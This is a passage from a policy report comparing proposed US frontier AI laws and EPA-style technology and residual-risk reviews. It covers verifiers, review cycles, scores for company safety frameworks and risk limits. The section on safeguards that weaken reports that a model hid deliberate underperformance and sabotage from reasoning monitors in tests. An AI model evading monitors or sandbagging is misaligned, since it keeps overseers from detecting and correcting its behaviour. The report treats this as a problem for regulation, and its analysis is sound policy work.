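The definition also compares total expected benefits with total expected harm, which could let a developer omit a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model's expected benefits could be reliably estimated at $100 billion and its expected catastrophic harm at $20 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut that harm to $5 billion. The model passes without the safeguard, even though it would prevent $15 of expected harm for every dollar spent. The definition has no counterpart to EPA's second step, the search for further affordable reductions.

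The verifier sets its reporting schedule based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, subject to the six-month maximum. It must also tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days if new information, unexpected capabilities or changes to a model lead it to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. Section 112 has no such provision, which is largely why the dispute over ethylene oxide arose.

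The bill would also require applicants for a verifier's licence to explain how their tests will keep pace with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technical change made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

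This system would start slowly. Suppose that Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the Under Secretary issued the licensing rules in July 2027 and the first verifier able to take on a client got its licence in January 2028. Very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report could come as late as July 2029. Until then the public would depend on developers' own reviews and compliance audits.

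### What happens after a bad report

If a verifier reports, for example, that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate and recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that would be enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's findings.

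The bill requires an assessment of residual risk, but none of these steps sets a deadline for corrective action. A developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports can owe up to $1 million for each day of violation. The list of punishable violations does not include failing to reach the acceptable level of risk or declining to carry out a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might create the missing duty to add protection.

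If the verifier thinks the shortfall creates an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict work on the model or its use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach is wilful. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), this is the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

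Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism is fair if "imminent" has its everyday meaning. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a chance exists, long before any disaster was close. A court might hesitate to approve such a broad emergency power, so it would be safer for Congress to write an ordinary duty to fix what the verifier finds.

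### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft's requirements for frontier models include transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and parts of it also went to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December.

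The November elections changed those plans. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the Energy and Commerce Committee in January, with Frank Pallone of New Jersey in line to lead it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

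The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her main change, outlined on 19 November, would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. The new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

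That change affects how quickly standards can rise. If the Under Secretary's yearly review changed nothing, a state could require a stricter audit under Trahan's outline but not under the July text.

### ARI's rising floor

ARI would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and could adjust it as computing power became a less reliable guide to capability. The eventual aim is to define frontier models by what they can do.

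The group's plan centres on a recurring review of the standard. Every framework would have to meet federal minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act against their operators' wishes or escape control. The regulator could add areas but not remove any. At each review it would draw on companies' published commitments, government testing, independent research and examiners' findings.

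ARI wants measures that a company has proved feasible to inform the minimum without capping it. If a developer showed stronger protection, the regulator could then require it of everyone in the next cycle. ARI does not want the regulator to average what companies do, which is how EPA calculates a section 112 floor. The group does not specify the length of a cycle, which matters because a minimum that rises every year would make a very different law from one that rises every eight years.

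The plan includes a no-backsliding rule. In ARI's fuller account, the rule resembles the drinking-water law, although ARI's summary implies that no standard could ever be lowered. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science had advanced, provided that the public's margin of safety was no lower than in the previous cycle. As with drinking water, someone would have to measure the margin to show that it had not shrunk.

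Examiners would check whether a company follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the framework meets the minimum, which it calls adequacy. ARI would let private verifiers take over much of the compliance work once enough good ones exist, but would never let the government delegate adequacy checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer hires a verifier to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. ARI would also pass examination fees through a public fund, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and hold verifiers liable for negligence when the government relied on their work. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

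ARI's proposal would let senior officials halt development or recall a model immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If the government filed in time, the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a limit that ARI doesn't specify. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would generally have to wait for a final order before a court could review the case, and a provisional order can last 45 days. ARI's proposal would give developers court review sooner, but officials would have only three days to gather evidence of a technical danger they may have just discovered.

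ARI's most unusual proposal is a reporting requirement in case AI progress outpaces the schedule. Each company would tell the government every quarter how much of its research AI systems carry out, using figures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that people check. It would also have to report a major change within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this design from the reports that listed companies file for investors.

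These reports could show that a review cycle has become too slow. Under ARI's plan, the findings can lead to tighter reporting duties for a company and inform the next cycle, but the plan doesn't state any power to start that cycle early. If the quarterly figures showed that research had doubled in speed, the regulator would still have to wait for the scheduled date or find grounds for an emergency order. A rule that shortened the cycle when the figures passed a set level would make better use of them.

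### The six compared

The table uses strict definitions. A technology review must re-examine a standard in light of new practice, so a company's only rereading its own framework does not count. A residual-risk review must determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Law or proposal | What someone reviews, and how often | Test | Who must act | Technology review | Residual-risk review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
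| California's SB 53 | Framework, yearly | Developer's own judgement | Developer | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework, yearly | Developer's own judgement | Developer | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer's compliance, yearly from 2028 | Audit | Developer and outside auditor | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework, every 12 months; reports on the most capable models, every 6 months | State of the art; developer's criteria for acceptable risk | Developer, under the AI Office | Yes, by the developer | Yes, by the developer |
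| FRONTIER Act | Minimum requirements, yearly; very large developers' safeguards, every 6 months | "Necessary or appropriate"; benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Under Secretary; licensed verifier | Yes, loosely worded | Yes, but with no clear duty to fix |
| ARI blueprint | Minimum standards, on a fixed cycle of unstated length | Best practice and safety science, with no loss of protection | Regulator | Yes | No |

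ARI gets a "no" in the last column because it names no acceptable level of risk and schedules no decision about one. A framework could therefore meet every minimum standard while the remaining risk was still too high. This "no" is the most debatable in the column, because ARI's examiners would look for dangers that the standards miss, and its regulator could demand more than any company has yet done.

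### Disclosure alone, and laws that expire

Some people would drop the regulator's review and require only that companies publish what they do. The AI developer Anthropic argued in July 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months. ARI concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise. If a regulator wrote a detailed rule today, companies might have to keep running a test that had become useless while the regulator worked through the next round of public comments.

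EPA's backlog makes that worry reasonable. A law that only requires disclosure avoids the problem because it sets no limit that could become obsolete, but for the same reason its requirements never tighten. Every company could have weak safeguards and still comply by publishing an honest account of them. Disclosure may still be a good first stage, since a regulator cannot base a standard on good practice until it knows what companies do. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also thinks that "freezing" rules in place will fail, but he concludes that the government should license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. Outsiders would then still judge whether safeguards are adequate, without the law prescribing a particular test.

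Industry groups object more to multiple sets of rules than to review itself. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard and warned in March that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers all state AI laws, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of reviewing a few developers' safeguards.

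Another way to address the fear of obsolete rules is a sunset clause, which makes the law expire unless Congress renews it. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years, following separate reviews of each main function and a study by the Government Accountability Office. Lawmakers would then have to decide, based on this evidence, whether the system had worked. Nine years would allow several rounds of standards on a short cycle, but only one on section 112's cycle.

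Congress may do nothing, as it did about residual risk after 1990. The old "ample margin" test applied by default then, but a sunset clause would end protection even if every review had been favourable. ARI reduces the damage by leaving states free to pass stricter laws, which would outlast the federal one.

A sunset on federal override of state law works differently, because its expiry returns power to the states. The June draft's override would have expired after three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The July bill's override has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who has proposed his own AI safety law, thinks even three years would be too long for states to wait when new risks appear. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate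 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

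## A recurring review of AI safeguards

The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would both have a regulator review minimum requirements for AI developers, but neither explains in detail how officials would use evidence to set a new minimum. Section 112 offers a starting point, but there is no agreed unit for the protection an AI safeguard gives, whereas EPA can measure the tons of gas leaving a chimney.

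### From evidence to a binding minimum

Suppose six developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has safeguards meant to block such help. To learn how well the safeguards work, the regulator can read the companies' frameworks, test reports and incident reports. It should also run the same test on every model itself, because results from different tests are hard to compare. Say its testers send each model 1,000 disguised requests for dangerous help, and the six sets of safeguards let through 10, 20, 40, 90, 200 and 350 of them.

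The regulator must then find out why the leaders do better. Perhaps they use classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request and answer, and retrain them whenever someone finds a new way around them. The regulator must also count the legitimate questions each model refuses, since a model that answered nothing would have no failures. If the developer with 10 failures blocks a third of ordinary biology questions and the developer with 20 blocks 1 per cent, the second developer's safeguards are a better guide to what all developers should do.

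For a category this small, EPA would average the best five performers. That gives a limit of 72 failures per 1,000, which three of the six developers already meet. The limit is this high largely because the fifth developer had 200 failures, more than the four better ones combined. A limit of 20 would protect people much better, and one company has shown that meeting it has little effect on ordinary users. The limit should specify the result rather than the classifier, so that companies can switch to a better safeguard.

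The minimum also needs a date. EPA gives existing plants up to three years to comply, but developers may release several generations of models in that time. They can often add a classifier without retraining the model, so a deadline in months is more realistic for them than for the owner of a boiler. A yearly review might run like this:

- **Months 1 and 2:** Companies file their evidence and the regulator tests their models.
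- **Months 3 and 4:** The regulator compares the results and proposes a new minimum.
- **Months 5 to 7:** The regulator takes comments and issues the final rule.
- **Start of month 9:** New models must meet the minimum.
- **Start of month 13:** Models already in use must meet it too.

This is much faster than EPA's combined reviews, which usually take 34 to 74 months. A regulator examining six companies would have less work than one examining hundreds of plants, but it would probably still need a shorter rulemaking procedure written into the law.

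### What twelve companies have promised

A regulator starting now would know more about what developers promise than about how well their safeguards perform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger. On each criterion, the researchers scored companies from 0 per cent, for not mentioning it, to 100 per cent, for meeting it to the highest possible standard. Companies scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another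 scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, while Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51 per cent by combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would therefore score nearly three times the median.

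Those commitments come from a wide range of companies. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for its management committee on AI risk, while ten of the others scored nothing. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers treated as the frontier. The researchers suggest that the frontier companies may have something to learn, or that companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises when nobody is pressing them to follow through.

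The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose criteria from industries with decades of practice. A score of 18 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a company does 18 per cent of what safety requires. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, but a regulator could not base a legal limit on scores from an adviser to one of the companies being scored.

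### A floor calculated from the best five

EPA's rule for small categories would set the floor at 26.4 per cent, the average of the five highest totals (34, 33, 24, 21 and 20). Only Anthropic and OpenAI reach it. The study's appendix gives slightly higher totals for some companies, which would raise the floor to 27 per cent.

EPA calculates a separate floor for each pollutant, and the nearest equivalent here is a floor for each of the four areas:

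| Area | Median | Best-five floor | Peer ceiling | Companies at or above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 25.0% | 47% | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 23.6% | 28% | OpenAI, Meta |
| Treating risks | 21% | 31.6% | 54% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Governance | 20% | 33.8% | 75% | Anthropic, G42, OpenAI |
| Total | 18% | 26.4% | 51% | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Separate floors are more demanding than a single floor for the total, which would let a company make up for weak safeguards with strong committees. Only OpenAI clears all four separate floors, because Anthropic falls just short on analysing risks.

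Neither version sets a high standard. Five companies out of twelve is 42 per cent of the industry, whereas in a category of thirty or more EPA would look only at the best 12 per cent. Twelve per cent of twelve companies is one or two, and the best two average 33.5 per cent. The fewer companies the law covers, the larger the share that five represents. If the law covered only the five that the researchers call frontier developers, the "best five" would be the entire industry and the floor would be its average, 24.8 per cent.

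The peer ceiling is a better model. It resembles EPA's floor for new plants, which is set for each pollutant at the level achieved by the cleanest similar plant. The regulator could treat the leading practice on each criterion as a candidate, check that it works and that other companies can adopt it, and require it if it passes. The regulator could also take candidates from companies too small for the law to cover. It should not automatically require all the leading practices, because no company has yet followed all of them at once, and a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

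### Promises and performance

A minimum score for frameworks would mostly make companies write better documents, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only whether each company committed to a process. They did not assess the quality of the process or whether the company followed it. xAI, for example, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them. A score could also be too low if a company has strong protections that it never describes in public.

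The method rewards detailed disclosure. Amazon scored 74 per cent for protecting its models from theft, the highest of the twelve, largely because it described its security over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. This information is useful, but nobody tested the security by trying to break in. Rankings also depend on which evidence is considered. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

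No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable level that its safeguards against misuse must reach, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. A regulator therefore can't simply take a limit such as 20 failures per 1,000 from existing frameworks. It would have to develop the test before setting the limit, and in the first cycle or two it might do little more than collect comparable results.

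### How often to review

As with a factory, the risk from AI keeps rising unless each review cancels the growth since the last one. This gives a rough idea of how often to review safeguards. If the risk from frontier AI doubled every year, a yearly review would have to remove half of it each time. A review every eight years would have to remove 99.6 per cent, because the risk would have grown 256-fold.

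Even a review that removed that much would leave people exposed to high risk in the meantime. In this table, the risk is 1 just after each review:

| Interval | Share each review must remove | Risk just before the next review | Average risk over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 75% | 4 | 2.2 |
| 8 years | 99.6% | 256 | 46 |

The doubling is an assumption. Nobody has measured how fast the risk from AI grows, and measures of capability don't measure risk. A model might do twice as well on a biology test without adding any danger, because its safeguards hold or because the test covers knowledge that was never the obstacle to building a weapon. A much smaller gain might let a novice finish one. Risk also depends on who can use the model and how well potential targets can defend themselves.

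Eight years between reviews would still seem too long if risk grew more slowly. If risk doubled every four years, a yearly review would have to remove 16 per cent of it to offset that growth, and an eight-yearly review would have to remove 75 per cent. Officials seem unlikely to find a cut that large at every review.

Shortening the interval between reviews helps only if new evidence arrives in time for the next one. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models give real help with biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A regulator that reviewed its minimum every three months would often see the same trial again. Companies also need time to build the safeguards the last review required.

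Testing can be more frequent than rulemaking. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to see how much better tools and further training had added to their capabilities. It seems reasonable to review the minimum safeguards every year and test each major new model between reviews.

The compliance period adds to the delay. If a developer found a better safeguard just after filing its evidence in month 2, the regulator would consider it in the following year's review. New models would have to match it about 18 months after the discovery, and existing models after about 22. At the assumed rate of growth, the risk would more than triple in 22 months.

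### Calendars, triggers and staff

Naver, a South Korean company, said it would evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. A law could similarly require reviews both at fixed intervals and after specified events. The scheduled reviews would catch slow changes that nobody reports, and the event-based reviews would let the regulator act on sudden ones.

Incidents are clear triggers for a review, but they come after something has gone wrong. New capabilities could give earlier warning if people could agree on when a model has them. Anthropic found its own preset capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected, with some models close to a level but not clearly past it. The company that makes this judgement also has a reason to delay it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an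 incentive not to declare that a model had reached a level, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or a pause.

A trigger works better if the regulator can observe it directly, such as a serious incident, an attack that defeats the safeguards of several companies, or a test in which a new model falls below the minimum. Under ARI's blueprint, an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can prompt an extra examination of one company. The law should also expressly allow the regulator to reopen the minimum for all companies after such events, so that companies can't argue later that the law allows only scheduled reviews, as EPA now argues about ethylene oxide.

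None of this will happen on time without enough staff, as EPA's backlog shows. An AI regulator covering five kinds of risk would write fewer standards than EPA, but if it checked six companies on each risk every year, it would do thirty examinations annually. ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't keep up with the volume of work.

Reading frameworks costs relatively little. Four researchers did all the scoring and checking for the study, which covered over 100 pages of frameworks. Testing safeguards is expensive, so the regulator could require companies to run most of the tests and repeat a sample itself. It could also review one kind of risk about every ten weeks instead of all five at once, which would avoid a pile-up of reviews like the one EPA faces in 2028.

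A late review shouldn't benefit the companies it covers. The law could make the proposed minimum take effect automatically if the regulator misses its deadline for the final rule. Companies would then have a reason to send useful comments early, though a badly drafted proposal might become binding.

### When the best practice is not good enough

A technology review can spread a good safeguard only if at least one company already has it. The scores suggest that a review would help more with governance than with risk analysis. In governance, the peer ceiling is 55 points above the median, and companies could also borrow risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banks or nuclear operators. In risk analysis, the gap is only 11 points, because even the leaders do badly. Stelling and colleagues think the governance gap may reflect companies' failure to adopt mature practices, while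 the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

The situation is worse for loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes or escapes their control. The median score for measures against it was 6 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30 per cent. Companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do, so a minimum standard based on their commitments would require little more than a research plan.

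The regulator can respond by requiring more than any company already does. ARI would allow this, and EPA does it when it goes "beyond the floor". The regulator might require a safeguard by a fixed date and restrict the most capable models until a developer has it. This would give companies a strong reason to do the research, but it could amount to a ban if the research failed. For example, RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible". Requiring that level now would repeat the difficulty EPA had with zero emissions in the 1970s.

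A more modest option is to raise the minimum only as far as someone has shown to be feasible, and to decide in a separate review of residual risk whether a model is still too dangerous. But the public would then depend heavily on that review for protection from the dangers that companies know least about controlling.

### When a safeguard gets weaker

Unlike a filter on a factory chimney, some AI safeguards may stop working as the systems they are applied to become more capable. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of deception or sabotage. This monitoring is useful only while the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

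OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, published on 3 September, reports that this kind of monitoring worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it hid deliberate underperformance or sabotage from the monitors.

These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. On the same page, OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Astra may therefore be less likely to misbehave but harder to catch when it does. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that reasoning monitoring "has no good substitute now".

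If the law only required developers to monitor their models' reasoning, they could all comply while the monitors caught less and less. A performance limit would reveal this decline. Suppose testers plant 100 acts of sabotage, and a monitor catches 95 of them on one model but only 80 on the next. If the law required catching at least 95, the developer would have to add other safeguards or restrict what the new model can do before using it. A test result should therefore apply only to the model tested, and developers should have to repeat the test for each new one.

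Section 112's method could make things worse here. If every developer's monitors declined together, a floor recalculated from the best current performers would fall too. A no-backsliding rule would require the regulator to keep the old level of protection, although perhaps no developer could reach it with the new models. That might delay useful products for a long time, but it would place the burden of the decline on the companies that chose the new design and give them a reason to find a replacement for the monitors.

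The regulator could also limit the design itself. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend an architecture used in Astra, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Such a standard would protect the ability to monitor reasoning before it was lost. It could also block a more efficient design that developers might have made safe in another way, so a limit on how many acts of sabotage go undetected seems the better starting point.

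### When companies hide or withdraw good practice

Developers, like factory owners, may hide a strong safeguard for fear that it will become next year's minimum. An AI regulator would therefore need EPA's power to demand data and the right to run its own tests. It could keep the details of security measures confidential and publish only the result that other developers must match.

Companies can also weaken a commitment before the regulator requires it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments that the companies added also count as changes, the share falls to 48 per cent.

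The companies' explanations often failed to make clear what they had changed. Where a company published an explanation, readers could not fully identify 64 per cent of the significant changes from it, and would miss 30 per cent even on a generous reading. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. These figures are provisional, because Zhu used AI models for much of the classification and no other person did it independently. But anyone can compare the documents. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold with the example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, and later removed the number and the dates.

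California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and Europe's Code of Practice requires a log of how and why the framework changed. Zhu wants companies to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information with almost no extra effort. The regulator could then base its minimum on the best practice any company has shown in recent years, not just on the latest versions of the frameworks. A company that had abandoned a practice could still argue that the practice didn't work.

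Anthropic's revision of its framework shows what a no-backsliding rule might do. In September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. It also turned some future safeguards, such as protection against model theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

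The change was smaller than it may sound. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using, and it promised to report on its models' overall risk every three to six months.

Anthropic argued that some safeguards are impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that if one developer stopped while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

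A no-backsliding rule that covered only safeguards already in use would have allowed the revision. A rule against weakening any published promise would have blocked it, but would have bound only the companies that had promised the most. Rivals with no pause commitment would have stayed free to continue, and every developer would have learned to promise less.

There is a better case for a rule that protects the common minimum. In the 2025 study, four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) scored 50 per cent for a policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. A regulator that reviewed best practice that year could have made a clear version of this commitment compulsory for everyone. Anthropic would then have had less reason to fear falling behind competitors under the same law, though it could still have feared falling behind developers abroad. The regulator would also have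 had to decide when a model has reached a dangerous level, which Anthropic found very difficult.

Version 3.0 also contains a small technology review. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective, provided the cost is similar. This is close to what EPA asks of a factory, except that Anthropic judges the evidence and the cost itself, and can act only on what its competitors reveal.

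## A residual-risk review for frontier AI

A promise to match a rival's better safeguard does not reduce a danger that no company can yet control. Someone would have to estimate the risk that remains after every developer has adopted the best available safeguards, and decide whether it is low enough. For factories, EPA measures the remaining risk as a person's lifetime chance of cancer and compares it with two reference points, 1 in a million and 100 in a million. An AI regulator would have to choose a measure and a limit.

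### Three tests of acceptable risk

The most direct test is a numerical limit on risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing the limit as probability multiplied by severity over a period, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. If the severity is hard to quantify, it proposes describing the harm in words and limiting its probability. Its example, given as an illustration and not a recommended level, is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

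Other dangerous industries already have numerical limits. The US nuclear figures below come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and the others come from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
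| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

A risk limit is of little use until the law defines the event it applies to. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gives the American limit for a nuclear meltdown as one in a million. Behrens and Özcan give that figure for a large radioactive release, and one in ten thousand for core damage.

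Koessler and colleagues make the best case for a numerical risk limit. It concerns the harm itself, and regulators can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons to see where more safety work would help most. If they set the limit in advance, a company can't look at its own estimate and then decide that this much risk is fine. The main difficulty is that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of these harms. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, much as EPA had a reason to think its benzene estimates were too high.

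So far, the published proposals do not set a numerical limit on risk. The Future of Life Institute would require companies to show national authorities that the risk of major harm is below "authorized levels", but it does not specify those levels. Developers have not supplied a limit either. In the study of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

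Most companies instead use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs certain safeguards. The advantage is that testers can look for an ability today, without knowing how many terrorists exist. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on these thresholds for now, and use a limit on risk to help decide where to set them.

A model's capabilities are only a proxy for its risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. The companies' thresholds could therefore be needlessly strict for one danger and too lax for another. Campos and colleagues address this by pairing each capability threshold with a level of performance that the safeguards must reach. Suppose the risk limit is 10 in 10,000 a year, and a model without safeguards would create a risk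 of 50 in 10,000. The safeguards must then remove 80 per cent of the risk. If the next model would create a risk of 200 in 10,000 without safeguards, they must remove 95 per cent.

The FRONTIER Act uses a third test, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. People accept some danger in return for benefits, and a fixed limit on risk could keep a very useful model off the market because of a small risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect that building a superintelligence today would most likely end in disaster, but even they say that a developer should stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. They also suspect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable regardless of the benefits.

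But this test requires two uncertain forecasts instead of one, and the developer has a strong incentive to forecast large benefits. If a company expected its model to produce $500 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the test would allow a 5 per cent chance of the catastrophe. Behrens and Özcan found that governments do weigh advantages against harm in other industries, but usually when they set the rules for a whole industry. That seems safer than doing it for each product with the maker's own sales forecast.

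A law could combine all three tests. In many industries, risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two, a company must keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, the upper limit could be a number, a capability threshold could determine when to check whether a model exceeds it, and costs and benefits could count only below it. This is close to EPA's two-step test, and it would stop a developer from leaving out a cheap safeguard because its model is profitable.

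Whichever test the law uses, it must specify what a model's risk should be compared with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now assess only "marginal" risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, small increases can add up without any single one looking serious. For example, if eight successive models each increased risk by 10 per cent over the one before, risk would more than double (1.1^8 = 2.14).

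### Why the benzene calculation does not carry over

EPA estimates cancer risk by multiplying a chemical's potency by the concentration that people breathe. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a chain of steps leading to an attack. Suppose that ten groups a year would seriously try to make a biological weapon, that an unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, and that safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting this help:

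10 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000 a year

If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 540 in 10,000. The highest figure is 729 times the lowest, while for benzene the ratio is about 300. The errors will seldom all run in the same direction, so the extremes are unlikely. Scientists can at least check their assumptions about benzene against the deaths of rubber workers, but there is no such record for biological attacks that used AI.

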